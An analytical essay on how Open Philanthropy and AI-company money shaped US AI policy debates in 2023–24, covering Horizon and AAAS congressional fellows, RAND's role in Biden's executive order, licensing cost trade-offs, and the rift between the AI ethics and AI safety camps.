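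Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained to Bordelon that "It's all kind of hidden." His remark applies better to another episode in the article. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wrote that he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the proposal and its authorship off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said Alstott wanted it kept private because it wasn't finished. The spokesman also said that Open Philanthropy's grants, more than $15 million that year, had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. Alstott worked for RAND, so his email isn't evidence about how Horizon's fellows behaved.

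The Senate's reports on outside-paid staff could settle part of the dispute. If an office named Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures as the source of a fellow's pay, and not just Horizon, Skaggs's charge would be much weaker for that fellow. Bordelon cited no such reports, and he did not say whether the host offices knew where Horizon's money came from when they accepted the fellows.

### Displaced attention

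Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy's network was fixated on speculative harms. She worried that this would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and the loss of privacy, and lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress might get only one chance to legislate.

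Together, the critics argue that AI is already harming people, while AI catastrophes are speculative, and that Open Philanthropy's money makes the catastrophes more prominent in Washington. Because Congress has so little time for technology, they say, any time it gives to catastrophes is taken from present harms.

RAND replied that analysts can and should discuss both. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian's argument was about Congress's limited time. The other replies addressed the charge that the funding was one-sided. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees don't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. A CSET spokeswoman said some of its researchers had emphasised present harms. Zwetsloot could point to a fellow who audited AI tools for equity.

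These examples show that the funding did not all support one agenda, though they don't show that it was balanced. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 specifically to study potential risks from advanced AI, and no comparable donor was paying for fellows to work on civil rights. Raji said her side was less coordinated and had less money and influence.

Witnesses from the network did get senators' attention. After Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". But a senator who fears AI might still vote for a privacy bill. To show that fellows displaced work on present harms, a critic would need a hearing or bill on those harms that a committee dropped to make room for one on catastrophic risk, or a record of how an office divided its time before and after a fellow arrived. Bordelon reported no such evidence,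 which would be hard to find because committees seldom record what they decided not to do. Fellows may also reduce the scarcity of staff time, since an extra specialist gives an office more hours to spend on AI issues of every sort.

The premise that Congress will act only once doesn't by itself favour either camp. A person who thought AI might well kill everyone would want Congress to use that one chance to prevent it. Venkatasubramanian asked what basis the predictions of catastrophe had and how likely they were to come true. Those are the right questions to ask about AI, but the answers don't depend on who pays the fellows. Funding matters to this charge mainly because it determines how often lawmakers hear each side.

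### Licensing and who pays for it

Raji argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime like the one Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. The others would drop out or never start, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". She worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring this about, to the benefit of OpenAI and Anthropic. The charge is regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would serve the firms they were supposed to regulate.

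Levine wrote that rules aimed at the most powerful models would instead burden "companies that already have vast resources", and that start-ups building less dangerous systems would gain because the rules would not apply to them. According to Bordelon, many AI experts disputed this.

Raji and Levine seem to have had different rules in mind. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that complying with a licence costs every developer $10 million a year. A small developer has revenue of $20 million a year and spends $2 million on training its largest model. A large developer has revenue of $2 billion a year and spends $400 million on training its largest model.

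| Invented rule | Cost to the small developer | Cost to the large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer needs a licence | $10 million, or 50% of revenue | $10 million, or 0.5% of revenue |
| Only developers that spend over $100 million on training a model need one | Nothing | $10 million, or 0.5% of revenue |
| Only developers that spend over $1 million on training a model need one | $10 million, or 50% of revenue | $10 million, or 0.5% of revenue |

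With no threshold, both developers pay the same sum, but the small one pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue. In that case the small developer might well close, and Raji is right. With a threshold of $100 million, the small developer pays nothing, the large one pays $10 million, and Levine is right. A threshold of $1 million has the same effect as none, so it isn't enough for sponsors to point out that their bill contains an exemption.

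A third hypothetical company complicates Levine's answer. This challenger has revenue of $200 million and plans to spend $120 million on a new model to compete with the large developer. Because that spending exceeds the $100 million threshold, the challenger would need a licence costing 5 percent of its revenue, ten times the large developer's share. It might instead spend $99 million to avoid needing the licence, and so stay out of the top rank. A high threshold therefore protects start-ups while they remain small, but leaves established companies with some advantage over anyone who tries to catch up.

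A regulator can also delay or refuse a licence. Cost calculations don't capture the disadvantage to a new company that waits a year for approval while its rivals are already selling. Venkatasubramanian made a related point, saying that any limits on who may work on "risky" AI would put today's leading companies in the strongest position.

Who would pay depends mostly on where the bill sets its threshold, what the threshold measures, and whether anyone updates it as training costs change. Bordelon reported no threshold for the Blumenthal-Hawley plan, and neither Raji nor Levine gave a figure in the remarks he quoted. They could have settled much of their disagreement about who would pay if they had had a specific bill and an honest estimate of compliance costs.

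They might still have disagreed about whether the outcome was bad. Alstott's proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. For people who consider such systems dangerous, one purpose of a licence is to reduce the number of companies able to build them, which Raji saw as the harm. This difference doesn't depend on anybody's investments, since a safety advocate with no connection to any company could favour licensing knowing it would reduce competition.

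### Instruction and selection

The charges often leave unclear how a donor's money is supposed to affect what an office does. A donor could tell the fellows what to advise or draft, either directly or through Horizon. Or it could pay for people who already share its concerns and then leave them alone.

Nobody has produced evidence, such as a leaked memo or a former fellow's testimony, that the fellows received instructions. Zwetsloot denied that they did, and the congressional offices that answered Bordelon said their own staff were in charge. The House Science Committee's spokesperson said its fellow worked under policy staff to advance the committee's priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness.

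The evidence for selection is better. In its early recruiting documents, Open Philanthropy openly sought people who shared its interests. More recently, an effective altruism website listed the 2026 fellowship of the Horizon Institute for Public Service under the heading "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon may not have chosen that heading, and it also recruits through universities. In its latest call for applicants, on a Rutgers jobs page, it asks for a demonstrated interest in emerging technology and doesn't require policy experience. Horizon's stated criteria are now neutral, though effective altruists may still be more likely to hear of the fellowship and to want it.

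Horizon's fundraising policy turns away donors who want a particular policy outcome, but a donor who simply wants more people in government to take AI risk seriously has no need to ask for one, so the policy does not exclude that donor. The Washington Examiner drew the same distinction about CSET. It cautioned that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to the think tank did not mean that donors had dictated their opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. It added that, according to some, this support still gives wealthy donors' preferences more presence in policy debates. Berger was fairly open about the long-term benefit, telling Smith that the technical experts whom philanthropy supports now could "get hired by the regulators down the line".

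Selection is not improper in itself. Senators hire people who agree with them, and every Horizon fellow needed a host willing to take them. But an office that cannot afford a specialist chooses from the candidates who come free, and a rich donor can greatly affect who those candidates are. Researchers could investigate how far this happened by surveying Horizon fellows and comparing their opinions with those of rejected applicants and TechCongress fellows. The survey would also test Zwetsloot's claim that his fellows held diverse views on whether AI threatens human existence.

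### How effective altruists reacted

Effective altruists argued about the article on their online forum, and several thought it unfair. One complained that Bordelon had held the critics to a lower standard than the defenders. Another was frustrated that he had followed Levine's reasoning about licensing by saying that many experts disagreed, without giving their reasons. Some also objected to Venkatasubramanian's questions about the basis and likelihood of catastrophe, because members of the movement had written a great deal to answer them. Another member replied that those writings were full of jargon and addressed to people who were already convinced. This member added that Open Philanthropy did influence Congress and that the movement had neglected to explain itself to outsiders.

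One commenter disliked the article's mocking quotations but thought it very reasonable to raise the investments, the board seats and the marriage as possible conflicts of interest. The commenter believed that Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for its own staff's gain, but did not think that people who trusted it less were acting in bad faith. The commenter also guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with ordinary efforts by companies and foundations to influence Congress, and invited others to show otherwise.

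One comment pointed to a conflict unrelated to profit. It cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and had written that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with AI companies. Elmore later accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation, PauseAI US, "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The article disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

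Elmore's suspicion has some basis in the 2017 grant, since Open Philanthropy had justified the $30 million mainly by the close relationship it would bring with OpenAI. A funder that values such access has a reason not to offend the companies even if it doesn't profit from them, so giving away shares does not remove that reason. But Muehlhauser has shared a list of public criticisms of leading AI companies by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees, so the wish for access did not stop all of them from speaking out.

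The commenter who cited Elmore also wondered whether people working on catastrophic risks should find visible ways to cooperate with those working on the harms of current AI. At least one other reader liked the idea.

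## How the dispute widened in the winter of 2023–24

Between December 2023 and February 2024, Brendan Bordelon published five more articles in Politico about outside money and AI policy. The first was about congressional fellows paid partly by AI companies.

### Fellows with money from AI companies

In October 2023, the month of the Horizon story, six other AI fellows started work in the Senate. AAAS, which has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, had recruited them as a "rapid response cohort". According to Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of the cohort's funding, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. The fellows worked in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and for the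 Senate Banking Committee. Two of the fellows had worked for large technology companies.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. Over dinner in July he told the head of AAAS that its next regular class would not start until September 2024, so Congress would have no AI specialists from AAAS while it was considering legislation. Mundie then asked friends for money in writing, many of whom ran the companies concerned. The programme went from idea to launch in two months. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI said he had not acted on its behalf. AAAS said the companies had no influence over which fellows it chose or where they went.

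Remco Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon had also given AAAS $150,000 in "leftover general funds". Nearly all of Horizon's money had come from Good Ventures at that point, so Moskovitz and Tuna were probably paying for a small part of a programme that Microsoft and Google also funded.

All this makes it hard to call Open Philanthropy's funding exceptional. Bordelon had found current or former Horizon fellows with four senators and two congressional committees. AAAS placed fellows with five senators and one committee in a single autumn, and Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from both programmes. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation also had technology fellows with two House Democrats, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought that arrangement was probably legal and almost certainly unethical.

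The companies also had a clearer conflict of interest than Open Philanthropy, since they sold the products that Congress was considering regulating. The Senate's rule about fellows with company or industry funding is hard to apply to a foundation, but it fits AI companies paying for AI fellows rather well. Bordelon did not report whether any of the six offices had considered the rule. AAAS could answer that it pooled the money and that the companies gave only about a third of it.

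Tim Stretton of POGO, who had criticised the Horizon fellowships, also objected to the fellowships funded by the five companies. He said most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff who worked on the Banking Committee. Open Philanthropy was still unusual in how much it funded alone, at Horizon and at think tanks. AAAS's main fellowship programme, with more than 270 fellows that year, got most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits, and none from the five companies.

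Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute said fellowships are so short that offices can hardly build lasting expertise, a problem that would remain even if every donor were disinterested. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, said two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third can. TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and later gave up corporate funding.

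The AAAS programme continued. UC Santa Cruz (2024) announced that one of its neuroscientists would join the 2024–25 cohort. Vanderbilt School of Medicine has since advertised the programme as the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, to which scientists can apply directly.

### RAND and President Biden's order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Days earlier, Jason Matheny, chief executive of the think tank RAND, had acknowledged that RAND helped with the order. In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND researchers had done much to shape the order's requirements for AI companies, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* (2023) summarised Bordelon's article.

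RAND and its critics disagreed about how much RAND had contributed. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Bordelon's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting rules. RAND's spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions could be true, since a substantial draft can still be an initial recommendation.

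Jeff Alstott's public testimony gives some idea of what RAND wanted. About six weeks before the order, he made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). He suggested special rules for any AI model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, several times more than any earlier system had used. The order set the same threshold and required developers of models above it to report their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy.

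In other respects the order was weaker than his proposals. Alstott wanted operators to report any computing cluster with more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set the threshold at a capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which 10,000 of the best chips of the time could not reach. It also required companies only to report what security they had, whereas he wanted the government to require good security.

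Most importantly, Alstott wanted independent assessments of the largest models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and suggested that the government could hold back unsafe models until developers had fixed them. The order gave no official the power to stop a release, so Cruz's letter overstated the match when it claimed that the order captured all six recommendations. RAND's ideas, or ideas it held in common with others, clearly reached the White House, but the order left out the part closest to a licensing regime.

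Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, told VentureBeat that his centre had no direct part in the order. He said its provisions on protecting model weights came from voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months before his centre published its report on the subject. Nevo found Bordelon's article conspiratorial in tone, because advising policymakers is "literally what we do" and RAND has done it for decades.

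Open Philanthropy's money probably did not give Matheny and Alstott their opinions or their access. They had worked together at the White House before joining RAND in 2022, and the first of the grants Bordelon counted came the following April. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy made that $5.5 million gift because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it. The grant record shows that Matheny could spend the money as he chose and that he used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, though Bordelon had described it as money for research on potential risks from advanced AI. As with the fellows, Open Philanthropy seems to have picked people whose judgment it already trusted and given them more resources.

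Open Philanthropy also gave RAND more in 2023 than Bordelon reported. He counted the April gift and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, which brings the year's total to about $26 million. An undated Open Philanthropy record lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND. If this is the May gift that Bordelon put at $10 million, the year's total was $30 million. All of these gifts were for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

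In April, Alstott had emailed a confidential licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he stressed in the email that the proposal was "not a RAND report". Five months later he argued at a Senate hearing, under RAND's name, that the government should review powerful models before release. If the proposal and the testimony were similar, he kept the idea private for only a few months. A different billionaire had founded the Omidyar Network, so Alstott may have been looking for allies outside Open Philanthropy's circle.

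### The House Science Committee's letter

The executive order gave much of the government's AI work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to pay outside organisations for some of the research. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about these plans. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the signatories, who included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

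The members complained about NIST's procedure and the quality of AI safety research. A spokeswoman for Lucas told Bordelon that NIST had informed committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public meeting or at a later briefing for congressional staff. The members wrote that findings in AI safety were often "self-referential" and had not benefited from experts' criticism, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported. They wanted NIST to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as anyone else with a federal grant.

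Nextgov's report mentions neither RAND nor Open Philanthropy. That connection comes from Bordelon's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023), which identified RAND as one of the two groups, citing two unnamed people. One was an AI researcher and the other worked on policy at a large technology company, which may have had its own reasons to dislike RAND's proposals. Both said RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy worried people on the committee. A footnote in the letter offers some support, since it cites a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. Lucas's spokeswoman would not confirm that RAND was involved. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

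The members can't have been hostile to AI safety research in general. In February 2024 Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, who had all signed the December letter, asked the House Appropriations Committee for an extra $10 million for the same institute. The Office of Rep. Haley Stevens published the request in *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Senators Todd Young, Heinrich and Rounds, who had all had Horizon fellows, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, had asked for the same amount in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). The senators' request can be explained without the fellows' influence, though a critic could see it there, because Stevens and Obernolte reached the same position soon after warning NIST about the quality of the research.

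### Researchers who would not give their names

Bordelon's last article of the year, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), described a clash between effective altruists and Washington's established policy experts. Some of the article concerned group houses, veganism and polyamory, which have little bearing on whether anyone's policies are sound. The more serious criticism came from AI and biosecurity researchers who doubted that the evidence justified so much attention to catastrophe.

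Several of these sceptics would speak only anonymously. One feared losing funding, and two others feared retaliation from groups linked to effective altruism that funded their organisations' work. A biosecurity researcher who called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration" also wanted to avoid trouble with funders. Bordelon reported no case in which Open Philanthropy had cut off a critic, and a donor cannot easily prove that it would not do so. Still, the fear is understandable in a small field with one very large donor, and it can keep people quiet even if the donor would never punish them. Someone who is afraid to criticise a funder openly is also unlikely to sign a public letter that the funder might dislike.

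Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said on the record that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", explicitly to win further grants from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. The second point doesn't address Connell's complaint, because a pandemic can be catastrophic without threatening human existence. The first is a better answer, though a center with a long-standing interest in a subject can still push its staff further towards it when a donor is paying.

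Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, was less cautious and publicly called the philosophical debate around effective altruism a distraction from AI policy. In VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* (2024), he said that RAND valued diversity of thought and was not set up for anyone to push an ideological agenda. His comments are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money had silenced RAND's staff, though a researcher at a small organisation that depended on the same donor might have found it harder to speak.

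The article also contained better evidence about lobbying than Bordelon had offered in October. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a strong interest in AI, said that few of the people who came to him about AI wanted rules on biased facial recognition. He thought the groups warning of catastrophe should also talk about such harms. He spoke just after a Capitol Hill film screening where Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute had urged him to restrict the public release of AI models. Lieu's remark supports the complaint that lawmakers heard much more about catastrophe than about harms such as biased facial recognition. But he was describing advocates, not fellows, and the Future of Life Institute got part of its money from a foundation that Elon Musk financed.

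Hearing more about catastrophic risks did not necessarily persuade lawmakers. Lieu gave Javorsky no commitment and doubted that AI posed a threat on the scale she described. Still, he had introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own, and he later joined the House request for more money for the AI Safety Institute. Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about existential risks but stressed that AI was already sorting job applications and choosing which advertisements people saw. Foushee, who signed the letter to NIST, had called the existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" at a hearing in October. She reached that view on the substance of the issue, without relying on arguments about funding.

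Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Bordelon described as an ally of effective altruism, defended the movement's sincerity and credited it with taking AI seriously years before most of Washington. He rejected the claim that safety advocates wanted to distract Congress from present harms. He said their critics belonged to "an ecosystem of astroturfed activists" (people whose campaign looks independent but is paid for by a few funders), and that donors had put billions of dollars into left-wing identity politics. Hammond cited no grants to the researchers who had criticised Open Philanthropy, and the billions he mentioned went to far more than AI. His charge has the same weakness as the cruder attacks on Horizon, since sharing a donor does not show that people are insincere.

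Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave a more careful defence. He wrote that concern about catastrophes did not imply "a dismissal of all other research", and that evidence about disasters that have not yet happened will always be limited. He noted that people had called Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics speculative before Covid. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a danger merely because it has not yet occurred, but it doesn't help much in judging how likely an AI catastrophe is, since people have also predicted disasters that never came. Berger acknowledged real disagreement among experts and said he had no wish to hide it. But he did not address the imbalance in funding, which the economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, called "overwhelmingly lopsided".

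### A lobbying group that ran out of donors

In February 2024, Bordelon turned to groups that lobbied for AI safety laws, in the article *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp Up Lobbying*. The charge of concealment applies less readily to lobbyists than to fellows, because lobbyists openly ask Congress for particular laws.

The Center for AI Policy was a lobbying group of this kind. Four volunteers without political experience started it in June 2023, and it had grown to ten staff by January 2025. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, with a government office that could block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. By 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and written a complete model bill. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had been an effective altruist for 15 years.

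In a 2025 appeal on an effective altruism forum, Green-Lowe wrote that the center had been unable to get money from "traditional donors" and would have to close unless it raised more within 30 days. He did not name the donors there, but given where he was writing, he very likely had Open Philanthropy in mind, among others. The center would have been an obvious group for Open Philanthropy to fund if it had been directing a single bloc towards strict controls on AI. Other possible funders included Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Coefficient Giving has said operate independently of it.

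Donors may have judged the center ineffective. Green-Lowe thought they systematically gave too little to advocacy and too much to research. In either case, they were choosing between rival strategies, and some people who badly wanted AI safety laws went unfunded. A centrally directed campaign would probably not work this way. But it does show how much these groups depended on a few donors, who could close an organisation by declining to fund it, without ever telling it what to say.

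Green-Lowe gave another example of poor coordination. His center was the only organisation that the sponsors of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act listed as an endorser. The bill would have provided $5 million to develop ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check who their customers were. Alstott had recommended customer checks to the Senate in 2023, and Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on biosecurity, yet no other group in its network publicly backed the bill. This may be partly because tax law limits how much charities can lobby.

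Green-Lowe also believed that the center had helped to end the press's "unhealthy interest in our movement's funding sources", but the Washington Examiner reported on Horizon's donors again later that year. Congressional staff often asked him what other groups thought of his proposals, so the center kept in touch with AI ethics advocates, open-source developers and the music industry. It sometimes signed their open letters in return for their signatures on its own.

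## Did funding keep the two camps apart on letters and bills in 2023 and 2024?

The Center for AI Policy traded signatures with AI ethics advocates, so the two camps sometimes cooperated. But in 2023 they mostly published separate letters and held separate events. Few of the people and organisations that withheld their names explained why, so it is hard to tell whether money kept the camps apart.

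### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be an organisation's own statement that it refused to sign a letter or back a bill because of who was funding the effort. Even such a statement could mislead, because a group might cite a funder when that sounds better than admitting to an old quarrel. A group that did object to the funder might instead say it lacked time, to avoid offending a donor.

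A change in behaviour is weaker evidence. Suppose a civil rights group endorses an AI safety group's letters for a year, then stops after a newspaper reveals that Open Philanthropy funds the safety group. The timing would suggest the money mattered, if the letters had stayed much the same and the civil rights group hadn't already known about the funding.

A group's absence from a list of supporters is very weak evidence that funding kept it away. The most obvious alternative is that the group disagreed with the substance, but it may also have missed the deadline or never received an invitation. The two camps may also have stayed apart because many AI ethics researchers felt that AI safety researchers had treated them with contempt, and because both camps were competing for the attention of the same journalists and lawmakers.

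People also complained about money for different reasons. Some objected that AI safety groups had far more of it than AI ethics groups, a complaint about fairness that needn't stop anyone from signing a letter they agree with. Others distrusted the donors' motives, which is a better reason to refuse to sign a letter the donors have paid for.

By these standards, there is little evidence that funding determined who signed. In the letters, statements and committee records from 2022 to 2024 described below, no organisation said it had withheld its name because of Open Philanthropy's money.

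### Objections that came before the Politico article

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), had lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. On 30 November 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed, she attacked effective altruism's funding of AI safety in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. She named Moskovitz among the billionaires paying for this work, along with Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. She argued that research priorities follow funding. In her view, these donors had helped start a race to build ever larger models, which companies then presented as steps towards safe AI.

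Gebru plainly objected to the donors and their ideas, not just to their having more money. She did not discuss whether to sign anything with the groups they funded. Her article also makes it harder to test whether behaviour changed once the funder became known. Anyone who followed AI ethics could have read about Moskovitz's role more than ten months before Brendan Bordelon wrote about the fellows in October 2023, so Gebru's colleagues did not first learn then who was paying.

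The next clash was over a letter dated 22 March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited 12 pieces of research. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported objections from four experts whose work it cited. One was Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who had written the cited paper on language models with Gebru and Emily Bender. She said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". If she meant donors, this was the closest any of the four came to objecting to the institute's funding.

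Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected to the letter's substance. She had argued in her research that AI already in use could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. She also criticised Musk, who had signed the letter and whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, but her complaint was about Twitter. She thought it "pretty rich" of him to endorse a warning about propaganda when misinformation on Twitter had reportedly risen since he bought it. Twitter's planned charges for data were also hampering her laboratory.

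Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that citing researchers did not imply that they endorsed all of it. Reuters did not report that the institute had asked any of the four to sign. Their comments therefore explain why they disliked the letter but not necessarily why they did not sign it, and the donor in this case was Musk, not Open Philanthropy.

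On 8 May 2023, 16 women and nonbinary experts, including Gebru, published a letter about who gets to speak about the dangers of AI. According to *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), by the media advocacy group Free Press, they criticised journalists for relying on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe. Their main example was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had recently left Google and begun to warn that AI might threaten humanity. They said he had dismissed concerns that many of them had raised for years. Their complaint was about attention and respect, and Free Press did not mention donors in its account of the letter.

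The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction three weeks later. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. This time Open Philanthropy was funding the organiser, but we can learn almost nothing about the effect of that funding from who didn't sign. The statement's only claim was that the world should treat extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and someone who thought the danger far-fetched could not honestly sign it.

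A more informative case is the 2023 statement by the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on AI ethics, because people from both camps signed it. The signatories, of whom FAccT lists more than 250, wrote that their research had long anticipated harms from AI "systems of all levels of complexity and capability", and they asked policymakers to use existing tools. Gebru signed, as did Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who both criticised Open Philanthropy in Bordelon's article. So did several people better known for work on extreme risks, including Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, David Krueger and Andrew Critch. Ben Winters, who had criticised Eric Schmidt's funding of White House staff, also signed, as did Marc Aidinoff, whose salary there Schmidt's venture had indirectly paid.

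People in the two camps could therefore sign the same text when they agreed with it. But this was an easy test of whether funding kept them apart. They signed as individuals, and the organisers of an AI ethics conference had written the statement, so nobody had to endorse an Open Philanthropy project.

In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three other groups held a briefing on AI and civil rights on Capitol Hill. A separate event is weaker evidence of a split than a missing signature, because groups often hold events on their own subjects. By September, Gebru had already made her case against the donors, and the quarrels over the pause letter and over Hinton were months old. Bordelon's article appeared on 13 October, so it cannot have caused the split, which was already visible, though it may have made it worse.

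Okezue Bell's group Fidutam objected to the money but cooperated with the other camp anyway. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement*, an undated submission to the Senate's AI forums, argued that wealthy effective altruists' focus on existential risk "diverts support away from groups addressing algorithmic injustice". It also accused leading figures in the movement of ties to racism. Yet Fidutam consulted the Future of Life Institute about long-term safeguards and had put members of a Stanford AI alignment group on its task force. It told senators to reject the "false choice" between present and future risks. Fidutam did not say whether it would have worked as readily with an organisation that depended on Open Philanthropy's grants.

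### Money among the other grievances

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper by Luke Thorburn and others, describes each camp's complaints about the other. It groups those of the AI ethics camp under four headings: disrespect, unequal resources, sloppy science and a lack of integrity. The paper leaves out some references and its reviewers' names because the subject was sensitive.

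Two of these involve money. AI ethics researchers complained that the other side had more funding, recruited students more effectively and got its people into influential positions. They also complained of conflicts of interest, including among political advisers. The paper cites Bordelon's article on both points, and again for the opposite camp, as an example of critics who called concern about AI catastrophe a fixation instead of answering the arguments for it.

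AI safety researchers also had grievances that had nothing to do with donors. They thought their critics dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI without good reasons, mocked people who raised it, and unfairly traced the whole concern to racism or eugenics. These grievances could equally have kept AI safety groups off the other side's letters.

The paper does not rank the complaints, but it calls the two camps' different estimates of the risk of out-of-control AI "arguably the main difference" between them, and says this disagreement feeds many others, including how to share out resources and whether people who warn of the risk are acting in good faith. If that is right, suspicion of the money is partly a result of the disagreement. Unlike people who think the danger is real, those who think it negligible will naturally wonder why else a billionaire would pay to reduce it. The money could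 also have influenced beliefs about the risk, as Gebru argued when she said that donors had made the danger look more credible by paying so many people to study it.

Campos and Schiff give a similar account in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on donors and organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI. They write that this sector "largely failed" to form coalitions with AI ethics groups, although the two had much in common. They say the two sides first disagreed over which harms mattered most, and that competition for attention and funding, along with a lack of mutual support, turned this disagreement into resentment. They also use Hinton as their example. Some AI ethics researchers criticised him for leaving Google over his own concerns when he had not reacted in the same way to Gebru's departure two years earlier.

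Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that the sector had meanwhile built strong ties with AI companies, whose interests were further from its own. The extinction statement got much of its publicity through those ties, because so many chief executives signed it. The ties also gave AI ethics groups a reason to keep away that had little to do with Open Philanthropy, since many of these groups wanted the executives' companies regulated.

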